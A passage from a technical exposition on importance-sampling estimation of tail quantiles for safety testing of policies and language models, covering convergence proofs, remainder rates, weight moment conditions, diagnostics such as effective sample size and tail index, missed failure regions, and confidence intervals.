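- r₂ = [G(q) − G(q̂)] − [Ĝ(q) − Ĝ(q̂)], the difference between the true and the estimated probability of a score between q and q̂;
- r₃ = u − Ĝ(q̂), the amount by which the staircase drops below u at the estimate.

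Adding the three definitions confirms the identity, and Rₙ is their sum divided by f(q).

If the density is continuously differentiable near q, a Taylor expansion shows that the straight-line error |r₁| is at most a constant times (q̂ − q)². When the weights are at most C in the tail, the bound on |q̂ − q| makes (q̂ − q)² of order (log n)/n.

The term r₃ is at most the size of Ĝ's step at q̂, because Ĝ is above u just below q̂ and at most u at q̂. The score has a density under P near q, so with probability one no two tests with positive weight share a score there. The step is therefore one test's weight divided by n, which is at most C/n.

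### Controlling the noise between the quantile and its estimate

The term r₂ is harder because q̂ depends on the same tests as Ĝ, and an inequality for one fixed threshold doesn't apply to a threshold computed from those tests. Sun and Hong avoid this problem by bounding the noise at all thresholds close to q simultaneously, so the bound also holds at q̂ when q̂ is close to q.

The proof has already shown that |q̂ − q| ≤ γₙ from some n onwards, so only thresholds within γₙ of q matter. There are infinitely many of these, but it is enough to bound the error Ĝ − G on a finite grid, because Ĝ and G are both non-increasing. At any threshold between two neighbouring grid points, the absolute error is therefore at most the larger of the absolute errors at those two points, plus the drop in G between them. With about n^(1/4)·√(log n) grid points on each side of q, this drop is of order n^(−3/4).

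At a single grid point, the noise is the error in an average of terms w·1{q < h ≤ q + x}, with a similar expression below q. Hoeffding's inequality would be too crude here. It uses only the range C, and would allow noise as large as the main error in the estimate. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance σ² of one term:

P(|error| > s) ≤ 2 exp(−ns² / (2σ² + (2/3)Cs)).

Few tests land in a narrow window, so σ² is small. It is at most E_Q[w² · 1{q < h ≤ q + x}], which is at most C times the deployment probability of the window. This bound is of order √(log n / n). The printed proof has C² in place of C, which is correct only when C is at least 1. In the ice example, where every icy test has weight 0.02, using C² would make the variance bound 50 times too small. Replacing C with 1 whenever C is smaller fixes the proof without changing the order of the remainder.

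Now set s to a constant c times n^(−3/4)·(log n)^(3/4). Then ns² is larger than σ² by a factor proportional to log n, and the other term in the denominator is negligible. A large enough c brings the probability at each grid point below 2/n². Multiplying by the number of grid points still leaves a finite sum over n, so the Borel–Cantelli lemma applies again. Of the three parts, r₂ is the largest, and for bounded weights

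Rₙ is at most of order n^(−3/4)·(log n)^(3/4), with probability one.

The exponent 3/4 comes from the variation in how many tests fall in the window. The window is about n^(−1/2) wide, so roughly n^(1/2) of the n tests fall in it. That count varies by about its square root, n^(1/4), and dividing by n gives n^(−3/4).

In the example with five surplus scores, their irregular spacing moves the estimate by about 0.6 km/h, while the typical total error is about 2 km/h. With 16 times as many tests, the total error shrinks by a factor of 4 and the effect of irregular spacing by a factor of 8. The ratio of the remainder to the main term therefore goes to zero, but only as n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

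Sun and Hong define the weight as a function of the portfolio value alone. In policy testing, two tests can have the same score but different weights, because the weight depends on all of θ. Their proof still works if C bounds the weights of all tests that score above a point slightly below q. A bound on the average weight at each score would not be enough for these steps.

The normalised version has a similar representation. It replaces u with u·w̄, where w̄ is the average weight. The main term becomes the average of wᵢ·(1{hᵢ > q} − u), divided by f(q), so the proof must also control the weights of ordinary tests.

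### How sharp the remainder is

According to Wu (*On the Bahadur Representation of Sample Quantiles for Dependent Sequences*, 2005), J. C. Kiefer found that the remainder for plain sampling has exact order n^(−3/4)·(log log n)^(3/4). Accounts of Bahadur's earlier bound agree on the power of n but differ in the logarithmic factors. Wu gives the bound as n^(−3/4)·(log n)^(1/2)·(log log n)^(1/4), Ghosh as n^(−3/4)·log n, and Sun and Hong as n^(−3/4)·(log n)^(3/4). At a million tests, Sun and Hong's logarithmic factor is about 7 and Kiefer's about 2, so Sun and Hong's bound for weighted samples may be larger than necessary.

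Kiefer's result also includes a constant that depends on the tail level u. Wu prints it with the square root of u(1 − u), while the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bahadur representation* has the fourth root. The fourth root fits the window argument, because the window's width is proportional to √(u(1 − u)) and the noise inside the window is proportional to the square root of that width. At u = 0.001 the two versions differ by a factor of more than 5.

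All these statements assume that u is fixed. Wu warns that quantile estimates behave erratically as the level approaches 0 or 1, so the orders above don't apply to a campaign in which u shrinks as fast as 1/n.

When the weights are bounded near q but have only a finite moment of order p in the tail, Sun and Hong's remainder Rₙ has order n^(−1 + 2/p + δ) or n^(−3/4 + 1/(2p) + δ), whichever is larger, for any δ > 0. Ignoring δ, both exponents are −2/3 at p = 6. The larger exponent is −1/2 at p = 4, the same as for the main term, and −1/3 at p = 3. This rate therefore doesn't show that the remainder is negligible when p is 4 or less. Sun and Hong prove that separately, in the weaker sense that √n·Rₙ converges to zero in probability, which means the chance that its size exceeds any fixed positive number tends to zero.

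That weaker statement is enough for most purposes, including proving that the estimate is asymptotically normal. Ghosh proved the weaker statement for plain sampling, assuming only that the distribution function has a positive derivative at the quantile. Chu and Nakayama (2012), in *Confidence intervals for quantiles when applying variance-reduction techniques*, extended his result to a class of methods that includes importance sampling.

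### How many moments the weights need

Glynn's 1996 theorem, as Nakayama reports it, assumes a positive density at q and a finite third moment of the weights, E_Q[w³]. Sun and Hong assume a finite moment of some order above 2, and only for the tail cases, but they also assume that the weights are bounded near q. Chu and Nakayama keep this moment condition but don't require bounded weights near q.

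The restriction to the tail matters most in practice. The tail version of the estimator never uses the large weights of ordinary cases, and a condition on those weights would rule out proposals that work well.

The order matters too. Suppose the hazard score has an exponential distribution with mean 10 under P, so that q is about 69 at u = 0.001. The evaluator draws scores equal to 60 plus an exponential variable with mean 6. About 22% of tests then score above q, and a test with score x has weight

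w = 0.6 · e^(x/15 − 10).

These weights grow without limit, and their moments in the tail are finite only for orders below 2.5. They fail Glynn's condition but satisfy those of Sun and Hong and of Chu and Nakayama. The proposal still reduces the variance of the terms in Ĝ(q) by a factor of about 140 compared with plain sampling. The weight doesn't exceed 1 until the score reaches 158, which happens about once in 12 million tests.

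The normal limit doesn't require finite moments of order above 2. Hult and Svensson prove it using a finite second moment of the tail weights and a continuous positive density near q. They treat the whole curve Ĝ as one random object and transfer its limit to the quantile, so they don't need summable error probabilities.

### What convergence needs and what the rates need

Sun and Hong correctly derive consistency as a corollary of their representation, since Ĝ(q) → u and Rₙ → 0, but this route suggests that consistency needs stronger assumptions than it does. The proof of the representation must first show that q̂ is close to q, and the two-threshold argument shows this without assuming a density or any finite moment beyond the mean.

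| Result | Condition on the weights | Condition on the score under P |
|---|---|---|
| q̂ → q with probability one | Q covers the tail | G(t) < u for every t above q |
| Exponential bound on the chance of an error above γ | Bounded in the tail | Same |
| Polynomial bound on that chance | Moment of order above 2 in the tail | Same |
| Representation with √n·Rₙ → 0 in probability | Moment of order above 2 in the tail | Positive derivative of the distribution function at q |
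| Rₙ of order n^(−3/4)·(log n)^(3/4) | Bounded in the tail | Positive, continuously differentiable density near q |

A hazard score that takes only whole values, such as a count of collisions, cannot meet the density conditions. Its estimated quantile is always one of the observed values, so an error below 1 must be zero. If G(q) is strictly below u, the estimate therefore equals the true quantile from some number of tests onwards, although the sample-mean representation doesn't apply.

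## What each assumption does and how it fails

Violating the tail coverage assumption is the most harmful, because the estimate still converges smoothly but to a value that is too low.

### Failure regions that the tests never reach

Suppose Q never draws from a region that scores above the threshold and has probability a under deployment. The average of w·1{h > t} then converges to G(t) − a instead of G(t), and the estimate converges to the smallest t with G(t) − a ≤ u, which is the quantile at level u + a. For exponential scores with mean 1, the quantile at level u is −ln u, so with u = 0.001 and a = 0.0005, q̂ tends to 6.50 instead of 6.91. The shortfall is ln(1 + a/u), so even a very unlikely region matters if its probability is comparable to u.

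Suppose the invented braking controller fails in dense fog as well as on ice. Fog makes up 0.05% of drives, and the controller always hits something there at more than 60 km/h. Fog then accounts for half the tail level, and the true quantile rises from 30 to 40 km/h. If the test scenarios contain no fog, the estimate still tends to 30. No one could detect this error from the scores, because a controller that handled fog perfectly would produce the same test results. The average weight tends to 0.9995 instead of 1, but with weights like those in the ice example, this difference would reach two standard errors only after about 15 million tests.

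Checking coverage takes little compute because evaluators don't need to run the policy. They draw θ from P, compute its density under Q, and count the draws where that density is zero. If none of 60,000 draws has zero density, the missed probability is below 0.00005 with 95% confidence, since (1 − 0.00005)^60,000 ≈ 0.05. The check only works if the evaluator's P includes fog.

With the tail version of the estimator, an evaluator may leave out cars travelling at 15 km/h, because they cannot hit anything at 30 km/h. The normalised version does not allow this (Owen, *Monte Carlo*, 2018). Suppose all 1,000 tests are on ice, so that each has weight 0.01. In the tail version, the running sum of weights exceeds nu = 1 at the 101st largest score, which is close to 30 km/h. In the normalised version, the equal weights cancel, and the estimate tends to the speed exceeded in one icy drive out of 1,000,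 which is 96 km/h.

A positive density is not enough in practice if Q almost never samples some of the failures. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai et al., 2021) analyses a standard normal input X that causes a failure when X ≥ γ or X ≤ −kγ. The evaluator knows only about the upper region and draws tests from Q, a normal distribution centred at γ. With γ = 4 and k = 0.9, the upper region has probability 0.000032 and the lower one 0.000159, so the evaluator has overlooked five sixths of the failures. Q samples the lower region about once in 70 trillion tests, and each such test has a weight above 5 billion.

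In any realistic campaign, the estimated failure probability therefore stays near 0.000032 instead of 0.00019. Arief and colleagues prove that the estimated relative error is also small with high probability. For 1,000 tests it would be about 7%. The estimator is unbiased and consistent here, but those properties don't help with fewer than trillions of tests.

Automated searches for a good Q can create the same gap. The cross-entropy method repeatedly refits Q to the worst cases found so far. Owen applied it to two independent standard normal variables and counted a failure whenever the larger one exceeded 6, which gives two equally likely failure regions. Over ten rounds of 1,000 draws, the fitted distribution moved towards one region, and the estimate was about half the true probability.

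### When the quantile is not unique

With Tetteh and Fleming's policy, G is flat at u = 0.1 between costs of 0 and 100. Under plain sampling, the estimate is 0 if at most a tenth of the tested episodes are bad and 100 otherwise. As tests accumulate, the share of bad episodes keeps crossing one tenth, so the estimate jumps back and forth between 0 and 100. In *Quantile estimation with adaptive importance sampling*, Daniel Egloff and Markus Leippold credit Feldman and Tucker with proving that an ordinary sample quantile crosses such a flat stretch infinitely often.

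However, the estimate cannot settle below q, because the step of the convergence proof that rules this out doesn't use uniqueness. It can still move up as far as the upper end of the flat stretch. For a hazard score, this means the estimate sometimes overstates the danger.

Egloff and Leippold extend Feldman and Tucker's repair to weighted tests, including tests from a proposal that adapts as it goes. They divide the tail sum by slightly more than n. In the sorting procedure, this means stopping when the running sum exceeds nu + m instead of nu, where

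m = (1 + η) · √(2nv · log log(nv)),

v is the variance of w·1{h > q}, and η is any positive number. The formula comes from the law of the iterated logarithm. According to this law, a sum of n independent terms with mean zero and variance v comes close to √(2nv · log log n) infinitely often, in both directions, but eventually stays within any larger multiple of it. On the flat stretch, the running sum is nu plus such a fluctuation, so from some n onwards it never exceeds nu + m. The estimate then stays at the lower end. Since m/n tends to zero, the repair doesn't change the limit when the quantile is unique.

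With a finite number of tests, the repair shifts the level being estimated. With 100,000 plain tests and u = 0.001, nu is 100 and m is about 17, so the effective level is 0.00117. The variance v is unknown in practice, and Egloff and Leippold suggest replacing it with 1/4, an upper bound when Q is at least as good as plain sampling. That raises m to about 340 and the effective level to 0.0044, which is useless for a one-in-a-thousand quantile. Evaluators should instead use the sharper bound from their derivation, G(q)(1 − G(q)), which is at most u(1 − u) for small u.

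The repair also lowers the estimate, which makes it less cautious about safety. By the same argument, subtracting m from nu instead of adding it makes the estimate converge to the upper end of the flat stretch. An evaluator who suspects a flat stretch can compute both versions and report them as estimates of its two ends.

Exact equality between G and u is rare, but near equality causes similar trouble. If Tetteh and Fleming's policy had bad episodes with probability 0.099 instead of 0.1, the quantile at u = 0.1 would be 0 and unique. With 1,000 plain tests, the estimate would still be 100 in about 44% of campaigns. It would take about 360,000 tests for the difference of 0.001 to reach two standard errors. A large jump between the estimates at neighbouring levels, such as 0.8u and 1.25u, reveals this problem.

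A policy's scores can have such gaps even when the test parameters θ vary continuously, with no gaps of their own, because a tiny change in θ can completely change the outcome, for example by determining whether a pedestrian detector fires. AlAli and Ararat (2024), in *Systemic Values-at-Risk and their Sample-Average Approximations*, prove convergence for networks of banks whose cash flows have a continuous distribution covering all positive values. Their result also relies on losses being a continuous function of cash flows, whereas a policy's score may not be a continuous function of θ.

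### Scores with only a few values

Suppose a judge grades a model's outputs from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. In deployment, 0.08% of outputs get a 4 and 0.04% get a 5. Then G(3) = 0.0012 and G(4) = 0.0004, so the quantile at u = 0.001 is 4. The estimate is still consistent because G(4) is strictly below u, but it can be wrong by a whole grade even with many tests. The estimate is 3 or lower in about 35% of campaigns with 10,000 plain tests, and in about 4% of campaigns with 100,000.

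The normal limit fails, however, because once the estimate equals 4 in nearly every campaign, its error multiplied by √n is almost always exactly zero. The usual standard error divides by the density f(q), but a graded score has no density. Software that estimates the density from the spacing between neighbouring scores gets a spacing of zero, so it reports a standard error of zero even at 10,000 tests, where a third of the estimates are wrong.

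The same problem arises in financial regulation. Egloff and Leippold test their estimator on a portfolio of loans with fixed sizes. The portfolio's total loss can take only finitely many values, and banks must report the 99.9% quantile of that loss.

Point masses far from q are harmless. The braking controller scores exactly zero in 99.2% of drives, which has no effect on a quantile at 30 km/h. The evaluator should look for ties close to q̂. If there are many, it is better to report Ĝ at each grade with its own standard error, because Ĝ is still an average and its normal limit doesn't depend on a density.

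### Weights that multiply along a trajectory

Convergence needs no moment of the weights beyond the mean, but their size determines how many tests it takes. The problem is worst when one test is a long sequence of random steps, such as sensor readings or the tokens of a generated text. The weight is then the product of one ratio per step. If the ratios are independent, so that their second moments multiply, a second moment of 1.02 per step gives

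E_Q[w²] = 1.02^1,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁸

over 1,000 steps. It takes very little to get 1.02. A coin that lands heads 57% of the time in testing and 50% in deployment is enough, as is shifting normally distributed sensor noise by 0.14 of its standard deviation.

In the sensor example, the logarithm of the weight is a sum of 1,000 terms and is normally distributed under Q with mean −9.9 and standard deviation 4.45. A typical run therefore has a weight of about 0.00005, although the expected weight is 1. Half of that expectation comes from runs with weights above 20,000, which occur about once in 230,000 runs under Q, so the average weight in a campaign of 1,000 runs will almost always be far below 1.

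If the failing runs have weights like these, Ĝ and q̂ are usually too low. A well-chosen shift avoids this by making the failing runs' weights small. But shifts at steps that don't affect the failure only add noise, so the evaluator should leave those steps as they are in deployment.

Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning often meet this problem because they use text sampled from one version of a model to update another. *VESPO* (2026) says that the variance of a whole response's weight grows exponentially with the response's length, and *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) calls this the curse of the horizon. In *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Barke (2026) warn that the corrections can become too extreme for float32, the standard 32-bit format, to represent stably. Evaluators should add up the log-ratios in higher precision and exponentiate only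 at the end. If they use the normalised version, they should subtract a common constant from every sum before exponentiating.

Training methods often limit the weights and accept some bias. *VESPO* points out that one such method, GSPO, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, so a short and a long response can receive the same weight even when their true weights differ greatly. Other methods truncate the weights, which Kim and Barke show amounts to changing the reward that training maximises.

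For a tail estimate, truncation is dangerous because it can only lower Ĝ. Kim and Barke's example has two successful responses with probabilities 0.01 and 0.04 under the original model and 0.10 and 0.02 under the one that generates the samples. If these were two failures instead, their weights would be 0.1 and 2, and the weighted failure rate would be 0.10 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.05, which is correct. Capping the weights at 1 gives 0.03, however many samples there are. (A defensive mixture also caps the weights, but does so by changing Q, which introduces no bias.)

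Short tests can have unbounded weights too. Suppose θ is normal under both distributions, with standard deviations σ_P and σ_Q. The weights' second moment is the integral of p²/q, where p and q here are the two densities, and it is finite only if σ_P² < 2σ_Q². *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (Metelli, Faccio and colleagues, 2018) prints this condition without the squares, as σ_P < 2σ_Q. If an evaluator concentrates the tests around a dangerous value with σ_Q = 0.6σ_P, the printed condition holds but the weights have infinite variance. Owen's corresponding rule for other shapes is that a heavy-tailed Q is safe for a normal P, but a normal Q is problematic for a heavy-tailed P.

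### What weight diagnostics can detect

The most common diagnostic is the effective sample size,

n_e = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size, n_e, equals n when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. If the weights were fixed numbers unrelated to the scores, a weighted average of n scores would have the same variance as a plain average of n_e scores. Metelli and colleagues give the corresponding theoretical value, n/E_Q[w²]. By that measure, 400 million of the 1,000-step runs above would be equivalent to one draw from P.

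Owen illustrates the diagnostic with a software project of ten tasks of random length, estimating the probability that it takes more than 70 days. When he made every task four times as long on average, 10,000 draws had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one draw had 43% of the total weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 draws, he estimated the probability at 0.000032, with a standard error of about 1% of that value.

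The effective sample size in that successful run was 7,470, less than 4% of the draws, although the run reduced the variance 1,200-fold compared with plain sampling. The formula for effective sample size includes the weights of ordinary cases, which the tail version never uses, so no single threshold suits every problem. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that importance weighting stopped stabilising the training of a small language model at the step where the effective sample size fell below half the sample. The same cutoff of half the sample would have rejected Owen's good proposal for tail estimation.

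A more relevant number uses only the tests that score above q̂:

n_tail = (Σ wᵢ · 1{hᵢ > q̂})² / Σ wᵢ² · 1{hᵢ > q̂}.

The estimated relative error of Ĝ at that threshold is √(1/n_tail − 1/n). In the ice example, 50 tests with equal weights lie above the quantile, so n_tail is 50 and the relative error is about 14%. The ordinary effective sample size, about 510, does not determine this error.

Both numbers use only observed weights, so they can look fine when the distribution of weights has a heavy tail that the sample hasn't reached. The tail index k addresses this by extrapolating. If the probability of a weight above x falls like x^(−1/k), the weights have finite moments of every order below 1/k. Cho and Xu (2026), in *Ordered Policy Optimization*, use k < 1/2 as the condition for finite variance and k < 1/3 for a finite third moment. These match the moment conditions of Sun and Hong and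 of Glynn, respectively. The earlier example that met only Sun and Hong's condition has k = 0.4. For k between 1/2 and 1, the estimate is still consistent, but its error shrinks only like n^(k−1). At k = 0.7, reducing the error tenfold takes about 2,000 times as many tests, compared with 100 times as many when the variance is finite.

To estimate k, the evaluator takes the largest weights, subtracts a high cutoff from each, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses. The generalised Pareto is a family of curves that approximates the far tail of most common distributions. For the tail version, the fit should include only tests that score above a point slightly below q̂. Cho and Xu also explain why inspecting individual weights is not a substitute for estimating k. In one of their control problems, most weights fall outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 that a popular training algorithm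 allows, yet the weighted average is reliable because very large weights are rare enough.

None of these diagnostics can detect a missed failure mode, because the weights that would reveal it belong to tests that were never run. In the fog example, the effective sample size is still about 510, n_tail is still 50, and the weights take only two distinct values, so no heavy tail appears. In the example from Arief and colleagues, 1,000 tests give an n_tail of about 180, and every failing test in the known region has a weight below 0.00034.

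Drawing some tests from P is of limited help in finding missed modes. If 100 of 1,000 tests come from P, there is only about a 5% chance that any of them lands in a region of probability 0.0005. To find missed modes, evaluators need separate evidence, such as incident reports, searches from many different starting points, or an engineer's list of ways the system could fail.

### When the weights themselves are wrong

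The weighting identity assumes P is known, but P is usually a model fitted to data. *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* (2020) calls the resulting error "input uncertainty" and argues that a complete analysis must quantify it alongside the simulation error. Running more tests reduces only the simulation error.

Suppose the evaluator estimated the share of icy drives from 2,000 logged drives, of which 20 were icy. The standard error of that share is about 22% of its value, which moves the quantile by about 3 km/h. Running more tests reduces the sampling error from about 2 km/h with 1,000 tests to 0.2 km/h with 100,000, but the 3 km/h error shrinks only with more logged drives. *A Nonparametric Bayesian Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Stochastic Simulation* (2019) notes that if the chosen family of distributions cannot represent reality, part of the error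 persists even with unlimited data.

We can translate an error in P into a change in the tail level. Let d be the total variation distance between the true and assumed distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. The true probability of exceeding any threshold is at most the assumed probability plus d, so the true quantile at level u is at most the assumed quantile at level u − d. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) reports closed formulas of this kind for optimisation problems. *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (2024) calls the adjusted level a perturbed risk level, and requires the assumed distribution to cover every outcome the true one could produce.

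For small u, this bound is often uninformative. If 1.5% of drives are icy instead of the assumed 1%, d is 0.005, and u − d is negative at u = 0.001. A bound on the ratio works better. If no tail case is more than r times as likely as assumed, the true quantile is at most the assumed quantile at level u/r. Here r = 1.5, so the bound is about 36 km/h, which equals the true quantile.

Evaluators can check how sensitive the estimate is to P without running the policy again. They reweight the existing tests under a different P, for example with ice on 0.5% or 2% of drives, and repeat the sort. Owen calls this a what-if simulation and cautions that the effective sample size falls as the alternative P moves away from the distribution the tests were drawn from.

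With language models, the probabilities under Q can be wrong as well. Developers often generate text with one program, an inference engine, and compute the text's probabilities with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs give different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters, because they round numbers and order additions differently. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few selected subnetworks, because a tiny numerical change can alter which subnetworks are selected. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the difference in token probability was small on average but could reach 1.0.

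Small errors matter if they all have the same sign. An error of 0.001 in each token's log-ratio multiplies the weight of a 1,000-token response by about 2.7, and the estimate then refers to level u/2.7 instead of u. Setting Q equal to P and computing the weights with the two programs can reveal these errors. Every weight should be 1, and any departure is numerical error.

This check can pass when the weights are badly wrong. Many systems generate text with top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step. If the deployed model does the same, P excludes the same responses as Q, so the restriction causes no error. Otherwise, Q misses every response that contains a discarded token. If the discarded tokens have a total probability of 1% at each step, over 99% of the deployed model's 500-token responses contain at least one.

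Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, point out that vLLM, a widely used inference engine, by default returns log-probabilities computed before it discards any tokens. Every weight then equals 1, so the average weight is also 1 and the effective sample size is n. The correct ratio at each step is the total probability of the tokens that remain, here 0.99, so the correct weights would average about 0.007 and reveal the gap. Li and colleagues recommend making the engine report the distribution it actually drew each token from.

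## How large the sampling error is

The convergence proof expresses the error in q̂ as a sample mean plus a small remainder, so the central limit theorem applies. By this theorem, √n times the average of n independent terms with mean zero and finite variance ψ² approaches a normal distribution with variance ψ² as n grows.

### The normal limit

Multiplying the representation by √n gives

√n·(q̂ − q) = √n·(Ĝ(q) − u)/f(q) + √n·Rₙ.

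If the score has a positive density f(q) at the quantile, then G(q) = u, and Ĝ(q) − u is the average of the terms wᵢ·1{hᵢ > q} − u, which have mean zero. Their variance is

ψ² = E_Q[w² · 1{h > q}] − u².

The remainder √n·Rₙ tends to zero in probability, so it doesn't affect the limit. As n grows, √n·(q̂ − q) therefore approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

(E_Q[w² · 1{h > q}] − u²) / f(q)².

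For large n, the standard error of q̂ is about ψ/(f(q)·√n). He et al. prove the same kind of limit without the representation. Because q̂ ≤ q + x/√n exactly when Ĝ(q + x/√n) ≤ u, they apply the central limit theorem to Ĝ at the threshold q + x/√n, which moves with n.

In the ice example, 5% of tests score above 30 km/h, each with weight 0.02, so ψ² = 0.05 × 0.02² − 0.001² = 0.000019. With f(30) ≈ 0.000069 per km/h and 1,000 tests, the standard error is 2.0 km/h. Plain sampling has ψ² = u(1 − u) ≈ 0.001 and a standard error of 14.4 km/h, so it would need 53 times as many tests for the same precision. The normal approximation puts the middle 90% of weighted estimates between 26.7 and 33.3 km/h, close to the actual range of 27 to 33. For plain sampling, it gives 6 to 54 km/h, while the actual range is 8 to 45. The approximation is worse for plain sampling because a campaign produces only one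 score above q on average.

*The Convergence Rate and Asymptotic Distribution of the Bootstrap Quantile Variance Estimator* (Liu and Yang, 2012) derives the corresponding variance for the normalised version. In the ice example, normalising raises the standard error by about 7%.

The proposal Q affects only the numerator of the variance. The density f(q), in the denominator, depends on the policy and on deployment. Where the density is low, a small error in the probability causes a large error in the quantile. Nakayama and Tuffin give an extreme example: 70% of scores are normal around 0 and 30% are normal around 10, all with standard deviation 1. At u = 0.3, the quantile is about 5, in the gap between the two groups, where the density is only 0.0000015. Suppose an evaluator wants a 95% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the quantile is below 10. Adding a multiple of the standard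 error to q̂ would take about 41 billion plain tests, while testing the equivalent statement G(10) < 0.3 would take about 61.

The number is huge because the interval is built as if the density kept its value at 5 all the way to 10. G would then fall by less than 0.00001 over that distance, but it actually falls by 0.15. If a safety requirement sets a threshold, it is better to test the probability of exceeding it directly.

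### Relative error

To compare problems with different units, Nakayama and Tuffin divide the constant in the standard error by the quantile:

relative error = ψ / (f(q)·q).

Dividing this ratio by √n gives the standard error as a share of q, so the number of tests needed for a given relative precision is proportional to the square of the ratio. The ratio is meaningful only for scores with a natural zero, because adding a constant to every score changes q but not the standard error.

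Suppose the score has an exponential distribution with mean 1 in deployment. Then G(t) = e^(−t), q = ln(1/u) and f(q) = u. For plain sampling, the relative error is √((1 − u)/u)/q. At u = 0.0001, q is 9.21 and the relative error is about 10.9. The relative error is the same for any other mean.

Now draw the scores from an exponential distribution with mean 1/r instead. A score of x has weight e^(−x)/(r·e^(−rx)), and the second moment in the tail is

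E_Q[w² · 1{h > q}] = ∫ e^(−2x)/(r·e^(−rx)) dx = e^(−(2−r)q) / (r(2 − r)),

where the integral runs from q to infinity. Setting its derivative with respect to r to zero gives the best exponential proposal:

r = 1 + 1/q − √(1 + 1/q²).

At u = 0.0001, r is about 0.103, so the proposal has mean 9.7, slightly above the quantile, and 39% of tests score above q. The relative error falls from 10.9 to about 0.38, so this proposal needs roughly (10.9/0.38)² ≈ 800 times fewer tests for equal precision. For a 95% interval of ±10%, the formula gives about 45,000 plain tests or 55 weighted ones. Both numbers are rough, and 45,000 plain tests would contain four or five scores above q on average.

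At u = 0.000001, the relative error of plain sampling rises to 72, while that of the best exponential proposal falls to 0.31. Splitting the relative error into two factors explains the fall:

ψ/(f(q)·q) = (ψ/u) × (u/(f(q)·q)).

The factor ψ/u is the relative error of the probability estimate, and the other factor converts it into a relative error in the quantile. Between the two tail levels, ψ/u rises from 3.5 to 4.3, but the conversion factor, here 1/q, falls faster, from 0.109 to 0.072.

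### Why heavy tails are worse

Nakayama and Tuffin also calculate the relative error of plain sampling for several distributions, all with median 2. A Weibull tail falls with the score t like exp(−(t/s)^k), where s is the scale and k is the shape. Shape k = 1 gives the exponential distribution, and smaller shapes give heavier tails. A Pareto tail falls more slowly, like t^(−a), where a is its shape.

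| Tail level u | Normal | Exponential | Weibull, k = 1/2 | Pareto, a = 3 | Pareto, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 12 | 32 |
| 0.0001 | 4.4 | 11 | 22 | 35 | 100 |
| 0.00001 | 11 | 27 | 55 | 110 | 320 |

Within a row, ψ/u is the same for every distribution, so only the conversion factor causes differences. The factor is 1/(k·ln(1/u)) for a Weibull tail, which shrinks as u falls, and stays about 1/a for a Pareto tail. If the probability estimate is 10% too high at u = 0.0001, the quantile estimate is about 0.4% too high for the normal distribution, 1.1% for the exponential and 10% for the Pareto with a = 1. Heavy tails spread the worst scores over a wide range, so moving a few ranks up or down the sorted list changes the estimate a lot. Estimating that Pareto quantile takes about 85 times as many tests as estimating the exponential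 one to the same relative precision.

A tail quantile can be much easier to estimate when scores have an upper limit. For scores spread evenly between 1 and 3, the relative error at u = 0.0001 is only 0.007, even with plain sampling.

Liu and Yang note that u/f(q) stays bounded for light tails and grows at most in proportion to q for most heavy tails. A proposal that gives a small relative error for the tail probability therefore usually gives a good quantile estimate too.

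### Confidence intervals when the density is unknown

Regulators may require a confidence limit as well as an estimate. Nakayama and Tuffin report that, for one type of nuclear accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires 95% confidence that the 0.95-quantile of the fuel cladding's peak temperature is below 2,200°F. Under the normal approximation, the upper 95% confidence limit for the quantile is q̂ + 1.645·ψ/(f(q)·√n).

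The numerator is easy to estimate:

ψ̂² = (1/n) Σ wᵢ² · 1{hᵢ > q̂} − u².

Chu and Nakayama proved this estimate consistent, even though its terms all depend on the same q̂. The density is harder to estimate, and there are three common ways to do so or to avoid having to.

As the tail level falls, the quantile q rises at rate 1/f(q), where f is the density of the failure score. Chu and Nakayama estimate this rate by estimating the quantile at two nearby levels, u − δ and u + δ, and dividing the difference by 2δ. The rate estimate is consistent if the density is continuous near q, the tail weights have a finite moment of some order above 2, and δ tends to zero no faster than 1/√n.

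The choice of δ can make the confidence interval too wide. *Using Sectioning to Construct Confidence Intervals for Quantiles When Applying Importance Sampling* (Nakayama, 2012) sets δ = 0.5/√n. At u = 0.001, this makes the level u − δ negative until n reaches 250,000, and the paper then uses the levels u/10 and 1.9u instead. For an exponential tail, the estimate of 1/f(q) from these two levels is ln(19)/1.8 ≈ 1.64 times the true value, and running more tests doesn't reduce the error as long as these levels are in use. The paper's simulations of a five-task project agree with this calculation. With 6,400 weighted tests at u = 0.001, the intervals were about 1.6 times as wide as those using the true density, and nominal 90% intervals contained the true quantile 99.4% of the time.

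A smaller δ works better in the ice example. With δ = 0.0002 and 1,000 tests, the two estimates are the 41st and 61st largest scores, typically about 5.8 km/h apart. The resulting estimate of 1/f(q) has little bias but a random error of about 22%. No single rule for δ suits every problem. Pan, Ko and Byon, in *Uncertainty Quantification for Extreme Quantile Estimation with stochastic computer models*, tuned δ separately for each case and still got very wide intervals. For a bending load on a simulated wind turbine, with 30,000 runs and u = 0.001, the estimate was 15,000 kNm with a half-width of 8,103, compared with 63 from batching.

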